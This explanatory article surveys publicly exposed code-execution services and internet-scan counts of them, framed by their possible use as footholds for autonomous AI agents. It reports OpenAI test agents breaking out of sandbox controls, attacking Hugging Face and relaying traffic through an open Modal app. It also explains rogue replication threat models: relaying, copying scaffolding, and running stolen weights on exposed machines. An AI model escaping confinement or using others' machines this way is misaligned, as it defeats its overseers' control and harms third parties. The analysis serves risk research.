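# Publicly exposed code-execution services as footholds for autonomous AI agents

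## What exposed code-execution services are and how an agent could use them

OpenAI reported that in July 2026, AI agents it was testing broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models and datasets. The company said one of the agents launched part of the attack from a web application that a third party had left open to the internet.

That application was a code-execution service, a networked service built to run code that its users submit. Programmers, scientists and students use such services every day, mostly behind a login. A service is exposed when anyone on the internet can use it without proving who they are. An exposed service gives an intruder a convenient foothold, which is a machine or account from which to carry out further activity, because somebody else pays for it and its traffic comes from somebody else's network address. Criminals have known this for years.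 The newer worry is about AI agents, which are language models connected to software that lets them take actions such as running commands or opening web pages.

### What the services do

The most familiar kind is the notebook, such as Jupyter, a web page where a person writes code that a server then runs. An analyst, for example, can type a few lines and see a chart appear underneath. The code can't be known in advance, so the server has to accept whatever is typed. Many notebooks also offer a terminal for typing commands straight to the server's operating system, as *No Keys to the Kingdom Required* (Karl, Musch and colleagues, 2022) reports in its study of 25 popular server applications.

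Continuous integration (CI) is the practice of merging and checking small code changes often. A CI runner is a machine that automatically builds and tests software when its source code changes. It follows the project's own build instructions and runs the program to test it, so it cannot do its job without executing unfamiliar code.

Cluster managers let an administrator add machines to a group, remove them, and send jobs to the group. The jobs are code, so whoever controls the manager can run programs on the group's machines, and there may be many of them.

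A serverless function is a small program that a customer submits and a cloud provider runs on request, without the customer managing a machine. Members of the public who call the function normally supply only input, such as a photograph to shrink, and cannot run other code. A function is therefore an exposed service in the sense used here if its author wrote it to accept code from callers and run it, but not merely because it has a public address.

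A sandbox is an isolated environment meant to keep the code run in it from affecting anything outside. Cloud companies rent hosted sandboxes to customers who must run unchecked code, such as students' exercises or programs that an AI model has just written. AI developers also run their own sandboxes. The ones in which OpenAI tested its agents could include a command line, Python, a browser and a way to install software.

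MCP servers, a more recent type of service, offer tools to AI agents through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting models to outside software. An MCP server counts as a code-execution service if any of its tools runs code. Some only look up the weather or search a company's files.

### Missing authentication

Many of these applications started on a programmer's own computer or a company's internal network, where outsiders could not reach them and a login seemed a nuisance. Karl and colleagues trace much of the present problem to that origin. Owners moved the software to the cloud and needed remote access to it, but they kept the lax access controls it had used in private.

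The result is missing authentication, meaning that a function that should require a login or key does not. An ordinary software flaw is a programming mistake that lets an attacker make the program do something its makers never intended, and owners can protect themselves by installing the makers' fix. When authentication is missing, the service runs a stranger's code just as it runs the owner's, because running code is what it was built to do. It can therefore remain open even if the owner installs every update on the day it comes out.

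Karl and colleagues count a service as exposed only if a setting or a default leaves it open. They exclude systems with an easily guessed factory password, since those do have a login, though a weak one, and systems where a bug lets an attacker skip the login.

A dangerous default is arguably a kind of defect, since the makers can change it in a new version, and several have. But a new default mostly helps new installations, and it does nothing for an owner who has switched the login off. Treating missing authentication as a feature also makes it easier to miss. Security teams find known flaws by consulting public databases and running scanners built on them, and missing authentication often appears in neither. When Karl and colleagues tried two leading commercial scanners on 18 applications that lacked authentication or could easily be made to lack it, one detected five cases and the other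 three. Those results date from 2022, and scanners may well have improved, but they help explain how a careful company could overlook an exposed service.

### How services come to be open

Some services are open from the moment of installation. Karl and colleagues sampled 25 applications, of which 15 were code-execution services (CI systems, cluster managers or notebooks). Eleven of those 15 fell within the study's scope. Six were open by default at the time, two had been open by default in older versions, and three became open only if the owner changed something. Three of the six that were open by default carried a prominent warning. The makers' reasons for open defaults are understandable. According to one build system's documentation, a new installation asks for no login because this suits a trial, and the owner should change this early on. Owners who are busy or never read that page end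 up leaving their installations open indefinitely.

Some code-execution services have adopted safer defaults. In 2016, Jenkins, a widely used CI system, began creating an administrator account with a random password during installation, and Jupyter Notebook introduced a similar measure the same year.

Other services start out closed, and a person opens them. An owner may remove the password so colleagues don't have to type it, or make an internal control interface reachable from outside to work from home. Often the change is meant to last an afternoon, but the service stays open until someone closes it.

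Other services are open on purpose. A teacher may want a class to run exercises without creating accounts, and a company may want visitors to try a product before they sign up. The application in the July 2026 case was also deliberately open. Modal, the cloud company that hosted it, described it as a customer's program, built to compile and run code from anyone on the internet. Modal added that it never opens sandboxes to unauthenticated traffic by default, and that nobody had breached its platform or the isolation between its customers.

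Adding a password to a forgotten notebook causes its owner almost no inconvenience, but it may defeat the purpose of a demonstration that was deliberately made public. In that case, the owner has to limit what a visitor's code can do once it is running.

### Relay, computing and a home for the weights

An agent could use an exposed service in three different ways. Public discussion tends not to distinguish them, but how alarming an incident is depends on which use it involves.

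The least demanding use is as a relay, which takes very little memory or processing power. The agent sends its traffic through the exposed service, so the recipient sees the service's address instead of the agent's. This can hide where the activity comes from and get around a rule that blocks the agent's own machine from contacting certain places. OpenAI found that its agent had used the customer's application on Modal as an outbound relay, including to query outside services and pass along results.

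Both companies say Modal's isolation held during the relay, and no other customer's work was harmed. That kind of isolation protects the provider and its other customers, but it does not by itself protect third parties elsewhere on the internet. Protecting them takes egress control, which limits what a machine may contact on the outside network and can be weak even in a sandbox with strong isolation.

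An agent can also use the service for ordinary computing, such as storing files, processing data, or running any program that would run on a rented server. One such program is the scaffolding that connects a language model to the actions it can take. *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (Kinniment, Sato and colleagues, 2023) describes the basic design. The scaffolding sends the model a goal and a list of possible actions, the model chooses an action, and the scaffolding carries it out and includes the outcome in its next message to the model. The cycle then repeats. The scaffolding needs little computing power and could run on almost any computer. The model needs much more, and in the agents that Kinniment and colleagues built, it stayed on the servers of OpenAI or Anthropic, which the scaffolding contacted over the network.

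An agent could therefore copy its scaffolding to an exposed service without copying the model. Each of the copy's decisions would still come from a model on the developer's computers, even though the copy would look independent because it runs as a separate program on another machine. If the developer cut off access to the model, leftover scripts might keep running, but the copy could make no further decisions.

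An agent replicates when it gets its own model weights onto an outside machine and running there, not when it uses a service as a relay or for ordinary computing. Model weights are the numbers that make up a trained AI model, and anyone who has them and enough hardware can run it. Replication differs in kind from the other uses because the agent would no longer depend on its developer's servers, and the developer could no longer end its activity by switching them off.

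Running the model itself on an exposed machine is also much harder, because large models need so much memory and processing power. GPT-J, a small open model from 2021, has about six billion weights. At two bytes each, they take up 12 gigabytes, which a good desktop computer can hold. A model with a trillion weights takes up two terabytes at the same precision. Holding it would require 25 graphics processors with 80 gigabytes of memory each, plus the working memory the model needs while it runs. Storing each weight in half a byte reduces that to seven processors, usually with some loss of quality. Graphics processors matter because they do many multiplications at once. Without one, a small model will run slowly, and a large one may be too slow to be useful. A typical exposed notebook or build machine may have no graphics processor, even if it would work well as a relay.

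The anonymous *Rogue AI Agent Tracker* describes an experiment in which researchers at the University of Toronto and partner institutions released an AI-driven worm, a program that spreads by copying itself between machines, in a closed test network of 33 machines. The worm used the captured machines that had graphics processors to do its reasoning.

The agent must also have the model's weights. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, but an agent running on a company's private model would have to steal them and then transfer an enormous file.

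### Rogue replication

Rogue replication means AI agents copying themselves and gaining resources outside anyone's control. The best-known early version of the idea comes from METR, a non-profit that tests what AI systems can do. METR, then called ARC Evals, proposed a threat model called "autonomous replication and adaptation" in July 2023, and returned to the subject in 2024 under the name "rogue replication".

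Kinniment and colleagues at METR defined the 2023 version by four abilities. The system can make money, for example through freelance work or cybercrime. It can turn money or other resources into more computing power. It can install its own weights and scaffolding on new machines and improve itself. And it can notice when a plan is failing and try a different one. A system qualifies to the extent that it can do all four without help. By this definition, an agent has to copy its weights as well as its scaffolding. An exposed service that could hold the weights would let the agent skip a step by supplying computing power that the agent had neither earned nor paid for.

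The definition deliberately doesn't require the system to be able to steal its own weights or escape from its developer. Kinniment and colleagues wanted a threshold that would still be informative if the weights had already leaked or been stolen. The threshold is therefore easier to reach than the word "escape" suggests, and it applies fully to open-weight models. The researchers were concerned about what might follow. A developer can test one model under observation, but it is much harder to put an upper bound on what thousands or millions of copies might manage over years, particularly if they spend their earnings on making more copies.

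The same researchers tested four simple agents, built on GPT-4 and an early version of Claude, on 12 tasks that they judged easier than replicating in the wild. *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (2025) identifies three of the tasks as relevant to self-copying: installing GPT-J on a rented server, writing a language-model agent, and making an agent start again after its machine restarts. In 2023 the agents completed only the easiest of the 12 tasks, and the researchers concluded that the agents were far from the threshold. They also warned that the tests could not rule out that the next generation of models would reach it.

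Redwood Research's *AI catastrophes and rogue deployments* uses a related term, "rogue deployment", which includes a model running from stolen weights on hardware that its developer does not control. An exposed service that hosted an agent's weights would provide something close to this. Unlike replication, a rogue deployment does not have to involve the agent being copied further.

Clearer terms became necessary in 2026 because newspapers had begun to call all of this "rogue AI". *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity* (Sourbut, 2026) distinguishes breaking in, breaking out, full escape and insider infiltration, using the Hugging Face attack as its running example. Breaking in is unauthorised access to somebody else's system, which human cybercriminals routinely gain. Breaking out means getting past one's own confinement, as OpenAI's agents did when they bypassed the controls that should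 have kept them off the internet. Both had happened by October 2026, when Sourbut was writing. Full escape and insider infiltration were still hypothetical, though Sourbut thought they were perhaps not far off.

Exposed services do not fit this scheme perfectly. An agent that submits code to a public demonstration has not broken in by any ordinary standard, since the owner invited code from everyone, but it may use the machine to break in somewhere else. To use the service as a relay or for ordinary computing, the agent only has to break out far enough to reach the internet, and its model can stay where it was. A full escape would require a place to run the model itself.

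## What internet-wide scans have found

How useful exposed services would be to an agent depends partly on how many there are and how long they stay exposed. Nobody keeps a register of them, so researchers estimate the number by contacting machines across the internet and seeing how they respond.

### How a scan counts open services

Most scans cover IPv4, the older of the two internet address systems and still the usual one for public services. It has about 4.3 billion addresses, few enough for a well-equipped team to try nearly all of them in a day. The newer system, IPv6, has far too many to try one by one.

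The scanner first sends a short message to every address and records which ones respond. A response shows only that something is running there. To identify the software, the scanner requests the page that any visitor would receive and checks it for known features, such as a file that only one application uses. This gives a count of reachable services, many of which may still require a password. Finally, the scanner requests a page that only the owner should see, and counts the service as open if it delivers the page without requiring a login.

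Careful researchers send only read-only requests, so they don't run code, guess passwords or create accounts. They call a service "open" if they can see its controls for running code. Such a service would very probably run a stranger's code, but they haven't tested this.

Many published figures include servers that require a login, because security companies and journalists often call software "exposed" if it is merely reachable from the internet. A headline about thousands of exposed servers can therefore include thousands with an effective login.

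### The 2021 baseline

Karl and colleagues ran the whole procedure on 3 June 2021, using 64 large rented machines for about 22 hours. They excluded reserved addresses and searched the remaining 3.5 billion or so for 18 applications prone to missing authentication. About 2.5 million machines were running at least one, and 4,221 of those machines were open.

Just over a thousand of the 4,221 were website systems or database control panels. An intruder can often make these run code, but that is not their main purpose. The other 3,199 were CI systems, cluster managers and notebooks, broken down below.

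| Application | Type | Reachable | Open | Share open | Open by default in 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GoCD | CI | 587 | 36 | 6.1% | Yes |
| Jenkins | CI | 2,440 | 80 | 3.3% | Only in old versions |
| Consul | Cluster manager | 9,447 | 190 | 2.0% | No |
| Docker | Cluster manager | 893 | 657 | 73.6% | Yes |
| Hadoop | Cluster manager | 923 | 556 | 60.2% | Yes |
| Kubernetes | Cluster manager | 706,235 | 495 | 0.1% | No |
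| Nomad | Cluster manager | 1,231 | 729 | 59.2% | Yes |
| Jupyter Lab | Notebook | 1,369 | 53 | 3.9% | No |
| Jupyter Notebook | Notebook | 9,549 | 313 | 3.3% | Only in old versions |
| Polynote | Notebook | 8 | 8 | 100% | Yes |
| Zeppelin | Notebook | 1,033 | 82 | 7.9% | Yes |

Default settings explain much of the variation between products. Docker runs programs in isolated packages called containers, and Karl and colleagues classed its control interface as open by default, along with Hadoop and Nomad, which distribute jobs among machines. Kubernetes, which manages containers across many machines, was closed unless the owner changed its settings. But defaults don't explain all of the variation, because GoCD and Zeppelin were also open by default, yet more than nine in ten of their reachable installations had some protection.

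The denominators also differ because each counts only installations visible from the internet, and some products are rarely exposed on purpose. Docker was extremely popular, yet only 893 machines exposed its control interface to the internet. Most owners have no reason to do this, and those who did probably made a mistake. The 73.6% is a share of those 893 machines, and the share among all Docker installations must have been far smaller. All eight copies of Polynote that Karl and colleagues found were open, despite a prominent warning on its download page. The warning may still have persuaded many other owners to keep their copies off the internet, where no scan would see them.

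By contrast, hardly any reachable Kubernetes installations were open, but there were so many installations that the 495 open ones almost matched Hadoop's 556. The average share of open installations across the 11 applications means little, because it is about 0.4% with Kubernetes included and almost 10% without it.

About 64% of the 4,221 open machines were on hosting companies' networks. Hosted machines tend to stay switched on and keep the same address, which makes them steadier footholds than home computers. Their providers can also contact the customers, and Karl and colleagues sent the large cloud companies lists of affected machines. Half of the open machines were in the United States and almost a quarter were in China.

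### How long the services stayed open

Karl and colleagues rechecked all 4,221 machines every three hours for four weeks. About a tenth closed within the first six hours. After that, the number of open machines fell by only 5 to 10% a week, and more than two thirds were still open after two weeks. After four weeks, 43.2% had gone offline, 3.2% were online but now protected, and over half were still open.

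The tiny share of repairs may understate how many owners fixed the problem. Owners had put some of the machines counted as offline behind a firewall, which solves the problem completely but looks the same from outside as switching the machine off. Some of the apparent repairs were half-installed websites where somebody, possibly an intruder, had finished the installation and set a password. The share of owners who noticed the problem and dealt with it could be anywhere from close to zero to nearly half.

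Notebooks stayed open considerably longer than CI systems. Only 101 of the 4,221 machines received a new version of their software during the month.

### AI model servers

The most detailed recent counts are of model servers, programs that load an AI model and answer requests from other software. Ollama, a popular free model server that people run on their own machines, has no built-in login. A normal installation accepts connections only from programs on the same computer, but a widely used packaged version accepts network connections, and many tutorials tell readers to allow them.

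An open model server is relevant here because it is already set up to run models, and an agent that wanted to run a model outside its developer's control would need suitable hardware. Strangers who reach the server can use its model at the owner's expense and change which models it stores. It is not quite a code-execution service, because visitors normally send it text and get text back.

Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Ollama in the Wild*, scanned the IPv4 address space for Ollama servers almost every day from 14 February 2025 to 13 February 2026. They counted only servers that gave the expected response to a request without credentials. They found 10,473 of these open servers on the first day and 16,821 at the peak in late April. The number fell to about 11,500 by July and recovered to 16,059 on the last day.

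Over the year, the scans found 152,137 different open addresses, more than nine times as many as on the final day. On an average day, about 775 open addresses appeared and 761 disappeared. Of all the addresses, 26.4% were found on only one day, half on five days or fewer, and about a tenth on at least 90 days. Because cloud companies reassign addresses between customers and home internet providers change them from time to time, one long-lived server may look like several short-lived ones.

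*Silent Brothers*, a joint project of SentinelLABS and the scanning company Censys, reports the best-known figure for Ollama, which is larger still at 175,108 hosts in 130 countries. That is also a running total, built up over 293 days, and 36% of the hosts were observed only once. SentinelLABS puts the persistent core at about 23,000, so treating the total as the number open at one time overstates it several times over. The two studies roughly agree when their figures are read as running totals.

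Higher counts followed in spring 2026. AI Productivity's *25,000 Ollama Servers Left Open to the Internet, 30% in the EU* reports a researcher's estimate for April, and longform.social gives 25,000 to 30,000 for 11 May, from comparing two search engines that index internet-connected machines. These counts aren't good evidence that the number of exposed servers has grown since February, although it may have. The search engines look in more places than Xu and colleagues did, and may still list servers that are gone.

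Daily scans by Xu and colleagues were already finding more than 10,000 open servers a day in September 2025, which rules out the 22-fold increase in seven months that AI Productivity describes. AI Productivity compared a much fuller later count with the 1,139 servers that the security company Cisco Talos had identified by September 2025. Cisco Talos had made a single query to a search engine, so it had found only a fraction of the open servers.

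Most of these servers seem to hold small models. SentinelLABS found that the most common size was 8 to 14 billion weights, on 26% of hosts, and that most models were compressed to about half a byte per weight, so 14 billion weights take up about seven gigabytes. The model that Xu and colleagues saw most often was smaller, a 271-megabyte download.

Some of the exposed servers may be powerful machines. *EU's exposed AI infrastructure*, by a researcher writing as insecurestack, examined 254 open servers in the European Union and found about 30 models in formats designed for recent data-centre processors. The researcher concluded that such processors were open to the public. But the stored models are weak evidence of this, since people often download models that their machines run slowly or not at all.

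SentinelLABS also warns that nearly half of the hosts had "tool-calling" capabilities, which it says enable them to execute code. This overstates what the scan can show. The label means that a model can write requests in the format outside tools expect. Another program has to receive each request and act on it, and the scan doesn't show whether the hosts have one. The figure is better read as the share of servers with models suited to driving an agent.

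### Reachable software and open software

*From enterprise chatbots to gooner caves*, by Marr of the security company Intruder, gives both kinds of count for four AI products. Intruder surveyed AI systems that businesses host themselves. Flowise and Langflow are tools for building AI agents and workflows, and Open WebUI is a chat interface for models that people run themselves.

| Software | Reachable | Open | Approximate share open |
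|---|---|---|---|
| Ollama | over 5,200 | 1,652 | 32% |
| Flowise | over 2,650 | 92 | 3% |
| Langflow | over 300 | 25 | 8% |
| Open WebUI | over 12,000 | 24 | 0.2% |

Together, these come to more than 20,000 reachable installations and about 1,800 open ones. A journalist could report either number as "exposed AI servers". The largest such figure comes from a survey by the same company, Intruder, whose account The Hacker News (2026) published under a headline about 1 million exposed services. That million is the number of services on the roughly 2 million hosts the survey started with, before anyone had checked which services required a login.

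Reports of rapid growth usually count reachable software too. According to Cybersecurity Dive, Censys found that the number of reachable Langflow copies grew 169% over nine months, while the number of copies of LiteLLM, which connects a company's programs to commercial AI models, almost doubled. If Marr's sample is representative, most of the Langflow copies would have required a login. Censys still regards every reachable copy as a serious problem, because flaws in Langflow have allowed strangers to run code without logging in. That is a fair reason to count reachable software, but the risk it describes comes from bugs rather than missing authentication.

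Comparing counts made by different methods can also suggest a false decline. OpenClaw is a program that people install to run an AI agent on their own machines. The security company SecurityScorecard counted 135,000 exposed copies in February 2026, and Censys confirmed 63,070 live ones on 31 March. Censys examined each service closely enough to recognise the program, and two companies' methods can easily produce counts that far apart on the same day. The fall of roughly 53% is therefore weak evidence that owners had made their installations safer, although longform.social treats it as a sign of that and some owners probably had. Finding a live copy also doesn't establish that a stranger could use it.

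Careful organisations tend to state the limits of their counts. Shadowserver, a non-profit foundation, scans most of the IPv4 address space every day and warns national security teams about what it finds. When Shadowserver (2026) published a count of about 2,000 reachable copies of a business security product in April, it added that this was not a vulnerability assessment. In July the news site Bleeping Computer, in an article listed on Shadowserver's *Media Coverage* page, cited the foundation's count of nearly 800 reachable copies of a web-development platform and noted that nobody knew how many were protected or how many were decoys.

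None of these newer counts covers notebooks, CI systems or general cluster managers, so they can't be used to update the 2021 figures for those services. Multiplying the old figures by the growth of AI software would be guesswork.

### What makes a count too high

A honeypot is a decoy system that records what attackers do to it. A good one is meant to look exactly like an open service, so scanners tend to count it as one.

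*Is That Really My X-Ray?* (Yaben, Elzer and colleagues, 2026) reports a scan for services that exchange medical images such as X-rays, which found 6,646 machines that appeared to offer one. The researchers excluded 2,625 of them (39%) for behaving implausibly, for example by running the service in too many places at once or by leaving out information that the technical standard requires. Of the 4,021 machines left, 42 refused the connection and 3,979 accepted it without any credentials.

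The filter may have removed some real systems, because a genuine but badly written program can break a standard. Yaben and colleagues also accept that one of their main tests might match real systems as well as decoys. The 39% figure can't be applied to notebooks or model servers, since the number of decoys depends on which software currently interests researchers and attackers. It does show that an unfiltered count can be far off.

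Karl and colleagues removed about 3 million machines that seemed to answer everywhere and offered none of the applications in question. They describe no further test for decoys that imitate a particular application, and neither do Xu and colleagues. Decoys could partly explain Xu and colleagues' finding that the most common version of Ollama over the year was a 2024 release without the fix for a well-known flaw, and that its share grew in the later months. Xu and colleagues suggest that owners install the software and then neglect it. That may well be right, but someone building a decoy would also have good reason to choose an old version with a well-known flaw.

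Old records are another source of error, especially in figures from search engines. Durumeric, Clark and colleagues (2025), in *Censys*, looked up 10,000 randomly chosen addresses in five search engines and then contacted the listed services directly. They estimated that 92% of the services listed by Censys were still there. For the other four engines, the share ranged from 10% to 68%, and one of them returned some records more than three years old. Two engines also listed many services more than once. All the researchers work for Censys, so their ranking of its competitors calls for some caution. Even so, a search engine that is slow to delete dead entries will appear to cover more of the internet than one that deletes them quickly.

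Misidentified systems can distort scan counts even more. Durumeric and colleagues checked search results for one type of industrial control software and found that only about 2,600 of the roughly 216,000 systems reported by the search engine Shodan were genuine. Shodan had matched two ordinary English words that also appear in replies from many unrelated web servers. Censys counts a system only if it can complete a valid exchange in the software's protocol.

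### What scans miss

Other errors make the counts too low. One machine can offer many services, each on its own numbered channel, or port. Most scans for an application try only the ports where it normally runs, so they miss it if the owner has moved it to another. Durumeric and colleagues estimate that Censys detects 97% of IPv4 services on the hundred most used ports but only 62% across all ports. Karl and colleagues scanned only the usual ports for their 18 applications, and Xu and colleagues scanned only the usual ones for Ollama.

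Scans can also miss services that are exposed only briefly. Durumeric and colleagues started 100 test servers to measure how quickly the search engines would find them. Censys took about 12 hours on average and Shodan about 76, so a notebook exposed for one afternoon may never appear in either.

A larger gap arises because many websites share an address. A browser sends the name of the site it is requesting, and the machine uses that name to choose which site to deliver. A scanner that has only the address may get an error page or the wrong site. According to Durumeric and colleagues, most web services respond properly only to requests that include the name. Karl and colleagues scanned addresses alone, which is one reason they call their count of 4,221 a lower bound. Intruder instead started from public logs of the certificates that websites use to prove their identity. This method finds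 named sites but misses machines that never had a certificate. Such differences in sampling may help explain why only a third of the Ollama servers in Marr's survey were open, since an owner who has obtained a certificate may also have added a login.

Cloud companies often give a customer's application a name on a shared address, which can make it harder for scans to find the kind of service that prompted the present concern. The application that OpenAI's agent used in July 2026 was a customer's own program. A scanner that recognises well-known products would probably not have identified it, even after finding it. Counts of Ollama, Jupyter and Docker, however thorough, do not include such one-off programs.

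IPv6 remains mostly unexplored. Censys checks IPv6 addresses that it learns about from other sources rather than attempting a full scan. Durumeric and colleagues argue that this misses little, because most services with an IPv6 address also have an IPv4 address. *Revisiting and Expanding the IPv6 Periphery*, a 2026 study of devices at the edges of networks, found only one open Ollama server. It also explains that this result doesn't show such servers are rare on IPv6, because the devices were mostly routers and similar equipment, on which few people would install a language model.

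### The limit on testing

A researcher could settle many of these doubts by logging in and running a small program, but that would mean using somebody else's computer without permission, which is usually illegal and might interrupt something important. Even a request that looks harmless can cause problems. Durumeric and colleagues report that one of their standard requests triggered a bug in some routers, and Censys stopped that scan until the manufacturer had a fix.

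Researchers disagree about how far scanners should probe exposed services. In *Revealing the Black Box of Device Search Engine*, Wu, Hong and colleagues (2025) set up 28 decoys and recorded visits from four search engines for a year. All four tried anonymous logins and collected more detail than they needed to identify the service, including lists of what databases contained. Only Censys let owners opt out. Durumeric and colleagues reply to criticism of this kind that a bare list of services would be little help to anyone trying to fix them, because it wouldn't show how serious an exposure was or whose it was. They add that Censys never tries to get past a login.

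Yaben and colleagues' scanner only opened a connection to the imaging service and requested confirmation that it was working. They never requested patient records, although an earlier study of the same kind of service had done so. Their results therefore leave some uncertainty about what a visitor could have reached.

Karl and colleagues deliberately collected no information about the hardware of the 4,221 machines, so readers can't tell from their count how many had a graphics processor, enough memory for a large model, or an unrestricted connection to the rest of the internet. These facts would determine what an agent could do with the exposed code-execution services.

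## Evidence on serverless functions, build runners and agent tool servers

Scanning IP addresses works best for software that has a dedicated address. Serverless functions, most CI runners and many MCP servers don't have one, so researchers study them through other records, such as DNS lookup logs, published source code, software directories, and data from security companies' customers. These records cover very different populations, so percentages that seem to measure the same thing often have different denominators.

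### Why address scans see little of them

A cloud provider usually gives each serverless function its own domain name but sends the requests for many functions through a few shared machines. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Dive into the Cloud*, traced how nine large providers do this. In their data, all 324,343 names on the newer of Google's two function services led to the same four IPv4 addresses, so scanning those addresses alone would reveal almost nothing about the functions. Most providers had one to three entry points per region, though Amazon's cloud service, AWS, had more than a thousand in some of its busiest regions.

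The machine that runs the function is also hard to find, because the provider starts it when a request arrives, may remove it soon afterwards, and gives it no fixed address. *Measuring the Risk of Exposed Configurations in Serverless Environment* (Kang, Datta and Pauley, 2026) therefore used published code and the public logs of website certificates. But those logs don't list AWS functions individually, because AWS uses one certificate for all the function addresses in a region, according to *Securing AWS Lambda function URLs*, an article by the cloud-security company Wiz.

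A CI runner often has no public address. It checks for jobs by connecting to the service that manages them, such as GitHub, a site where developers store and share code. Because the runner makes the connection, it still works if its owner blocks all incoming connections. The project's settings determine whether a stranger can get code onto it. The open copies of Jenkins and GoCD in the 2021 scan were central servers, which do have web pages.

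Many MCP servers run only on their user's computer, where outside scans can't reach them. Others run on hosting platforms whose customers share a web domain. Search engines for internet-connected machines list some of these, and researchers find more through software directories.

### Serverless functions

The main academic count of serverless functions is by Liu and colleagues. They obtained records from April 2022 to March 2024 from a large Chinese operator of DNS, the system that translates domain names into addresses. The records contained 531,089 domain names in the formats that providers use for functions. For 410,460 of these, the name alone identified the function, so the researchers sent each one a simple request with no input, and 402,109 replied.

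Of those replies, 89.31% were "not found", 3.14% were normal and 0.13% were "unauthorised". The last figure doesn't show how many working functions require a login, although Liu and colleagues take it as a sign that access restrictions are largely absent. About 81% of the functions had been active on only one day, so owners had probably deleted many of them before the researchers queried them. Most providers return "not found" for a deleted function, and a working function can give the same reply if its full address is longer than its name. A locked function may reply "forbidden" instead of "unauthorised", and AWS returns "forbidden" for deleted functions too.

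The 3.14% figure (12,642 functions) is more informative, since these functions replied normally to a stranger. But it isn't the share of working functions open to the public, because the denominator includes deleted functions and the numerator leaves out open functions that need a longer address or particular input.

A normal reply does not by itself make a function an exposed service in the sense used here. Wiz points out that a stranger must also work out what input the function accepts, and it discusses strangers running their own programs only on functions with a software flaw. Liu and colleagues did not test whether any function would run submitted code.

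Liu and colleagues identified 61 functions that already passed messages to OpenAI's services or offered a way to use them, and four that worked as more general relays for getting around national restrictions. They searched the functions' replies for keywords, so they probably missed some.

The same study reports that 4.89% of functions were "abused", counting only the 12,138 whose normal replies had any content. The abusers were mostly the functions' own creators, who used them for things such as gambling sites, so the figure doesn't show how many functions a stranger could take over.

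The 531,089 names are neither a world total nor a representative sample. The DNS records came mainly from users in China. Liu and colleagues left out Microsoft's Azure because its functions share a naming system with ordinary websites. They also left out functions that receive requests through a separate gateway service.

Default settings offer some indirect evidence that a public function on the largest platforms usually reflects a choice by its owner. According to Liu and colleagues, AWS, Google and the Chinese provider Aliyun require authentication by default, and AWS shows owners a prominent red warning if they turn it off. Baidu made new functions public by default and gave no warning, but it accounted for only 753 of the names, even in data that should favour Chinese companies. Palo Alto Networks explains that an Azure function is open to anyone only if its application accepts callers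 without a login and the function's own setting is "anonymous".

In *The Risk of Exposed Cloud Functions and How to Harden*, de Jong (2026) writes that security consultants at Google's Mandiant frequently find public serverless applications without authentication, often because the business needs them to be public. De Jong gives no count, and Mandiant's clients are organisations that have paid for a security assessment, so the finding can't be used to estimate what percentage of serverless applications are exposed this way.

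Larger commercial surveys don't report what share of functions can be called without a login. Datadog's *State of Cloud Security* (2026), updated in November, covers thousands of organisations that use the company's monitoring products. It reports on old access keys, software flaws and several other weaknesses, but doesn't include this figure. Wiz sells a product that checks for such functions in customers' accounts, so it may well have the data for an estimate, though only for its own customers.

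Published code provides another partial view. Kang and colleagues examined 16,530 public code collections for serverless applications and found 140 addresses of AWS functions and 903 of Google functions. They had not yet checked how many of these addresses worked or required a login. They also found about 4,000 cloud access keys that did not look like placeholders, but for ethical reasons they did not try them. Anyone who finds a working key in public code could use it to open a locked function, but a survey of missing authentication would still count that function as locked.

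### CI workflows and runners

A GitHub workflow is a file, stored with a project's code, that lists the steps a runner carries out and the events that start it. *Demystifying and Detecting Agentic Workflow Injection Vulnerabilities in GitHub Actions* (2026) explains that these events can include a proposed change or a newly reported problem. Outsiders can propose changes to many public projects, and maintainers want to test these changes before accepting them, which means running the outsiders' code.

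By default, GitHub limits what code submitted by an outsider can do. It runs each job on a fresh virtual machine, and a job that tests an outsider's change normally gets neither the project's stored passwords nor permission to alter the project. The outsider gets some temporary computing, which a free account might also provide. Surveys mostly look for workflows that remove these limits or run an outsider's text as commands. *Unpacking Security Scanners for GitHub Actions Workflows* (2026) uses the terms "privileged trigger" and "injection" for these two weaknesses.

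The most direct recent figure comes from Datadog's *The case for GitHub Actions security after recent supply chain attacks* (2026), which reports that 38% of organisations had at least one workflow with a weakness of either kind. The figure is from research for a February 2026 report, and the article doesn't give the sample size. A company with a thousand workflows counts even if only one is weak, so the share of weak workflows could be far below 38%. Datadog also doesn't separate public projects from private ones, where an outsider normally can't propose a change.

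No one can estimate prevalence from successful attacks either. Datadog reported that an AI-driven campaign in 2026 ran code in more than half of the projects it targeted, but those projects were not a random sample.

*An Empirical Study on Workflows and Security Policies in Popular GitHub Repositories* (Ayala and Garcia, 2023) found workflows enabled in 37% of about 173,000 popular projects, and in 57% of 2,040 leading projects across 34 programming languages. A survey of all projects will therefore give a much lower rate of weak workflows than a survey of only those with workflows. Both shares may well have changed since 2023.

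*Missing Security-Fix Backporting for GitHub Actions Workflows* (Ma, Shi and colleagues, 2026) is a much larger but narrower study of public projects. In 24,238 projects whose maintainers had fixed a workflow weakness in the main version, the researchers checked whether it remained in the release branches, which are older versions kept for users who can't move to the latest one. The weakness remained in 224,392 of 474,490 branches, or 47.3%. More than a third of the branches didn't contain the workflow in question, and excluding those raises the share to 74.0%.

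Most of these weaknesses would not by themselves let an outsider run code. Some of the most persistent involve workflows that download other people's components without pinning an exact version, which is dangerous mainly if someone tampers with a component. The weaknesses most relevant here are dangerous triggers, left unfixed in 33.0% of branches, and injection, left unfixed in 66.4%. Each percentage counts only branches that had the workflow and whose project had already fixed that kind of weakness in its main version. The percentages therefore show how thoroughly maintainers apply a fix, not what share of all projects is open to outsiders.

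Within those limits, the evidence is fairly strong. Two of the researchers checked the scanner by hand on 200 workflow files and found that 96.8% of its warnings were correct and that it missed few weaknesses. The share was about the same among branches updated within six months of the June 2026 audit, so neglected branches don't explain the result. When maintainers deliberately carried a fix over to an older branch, the median delay was 243 days. But the scanner reads workflow files without running them, so Ma and colleagues did not establish how many of the weaknesses an outsider could have exploited.

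Some owners connect their own machines as "self-hosted runners". These could make better footholds than GitHub's temporary machines, because they may stay switched on and keep files between jobs. Datadog warns in its product documentation against using them for public projects, partly because code from an untrusted contributor could alter the machine or reach its passwords.

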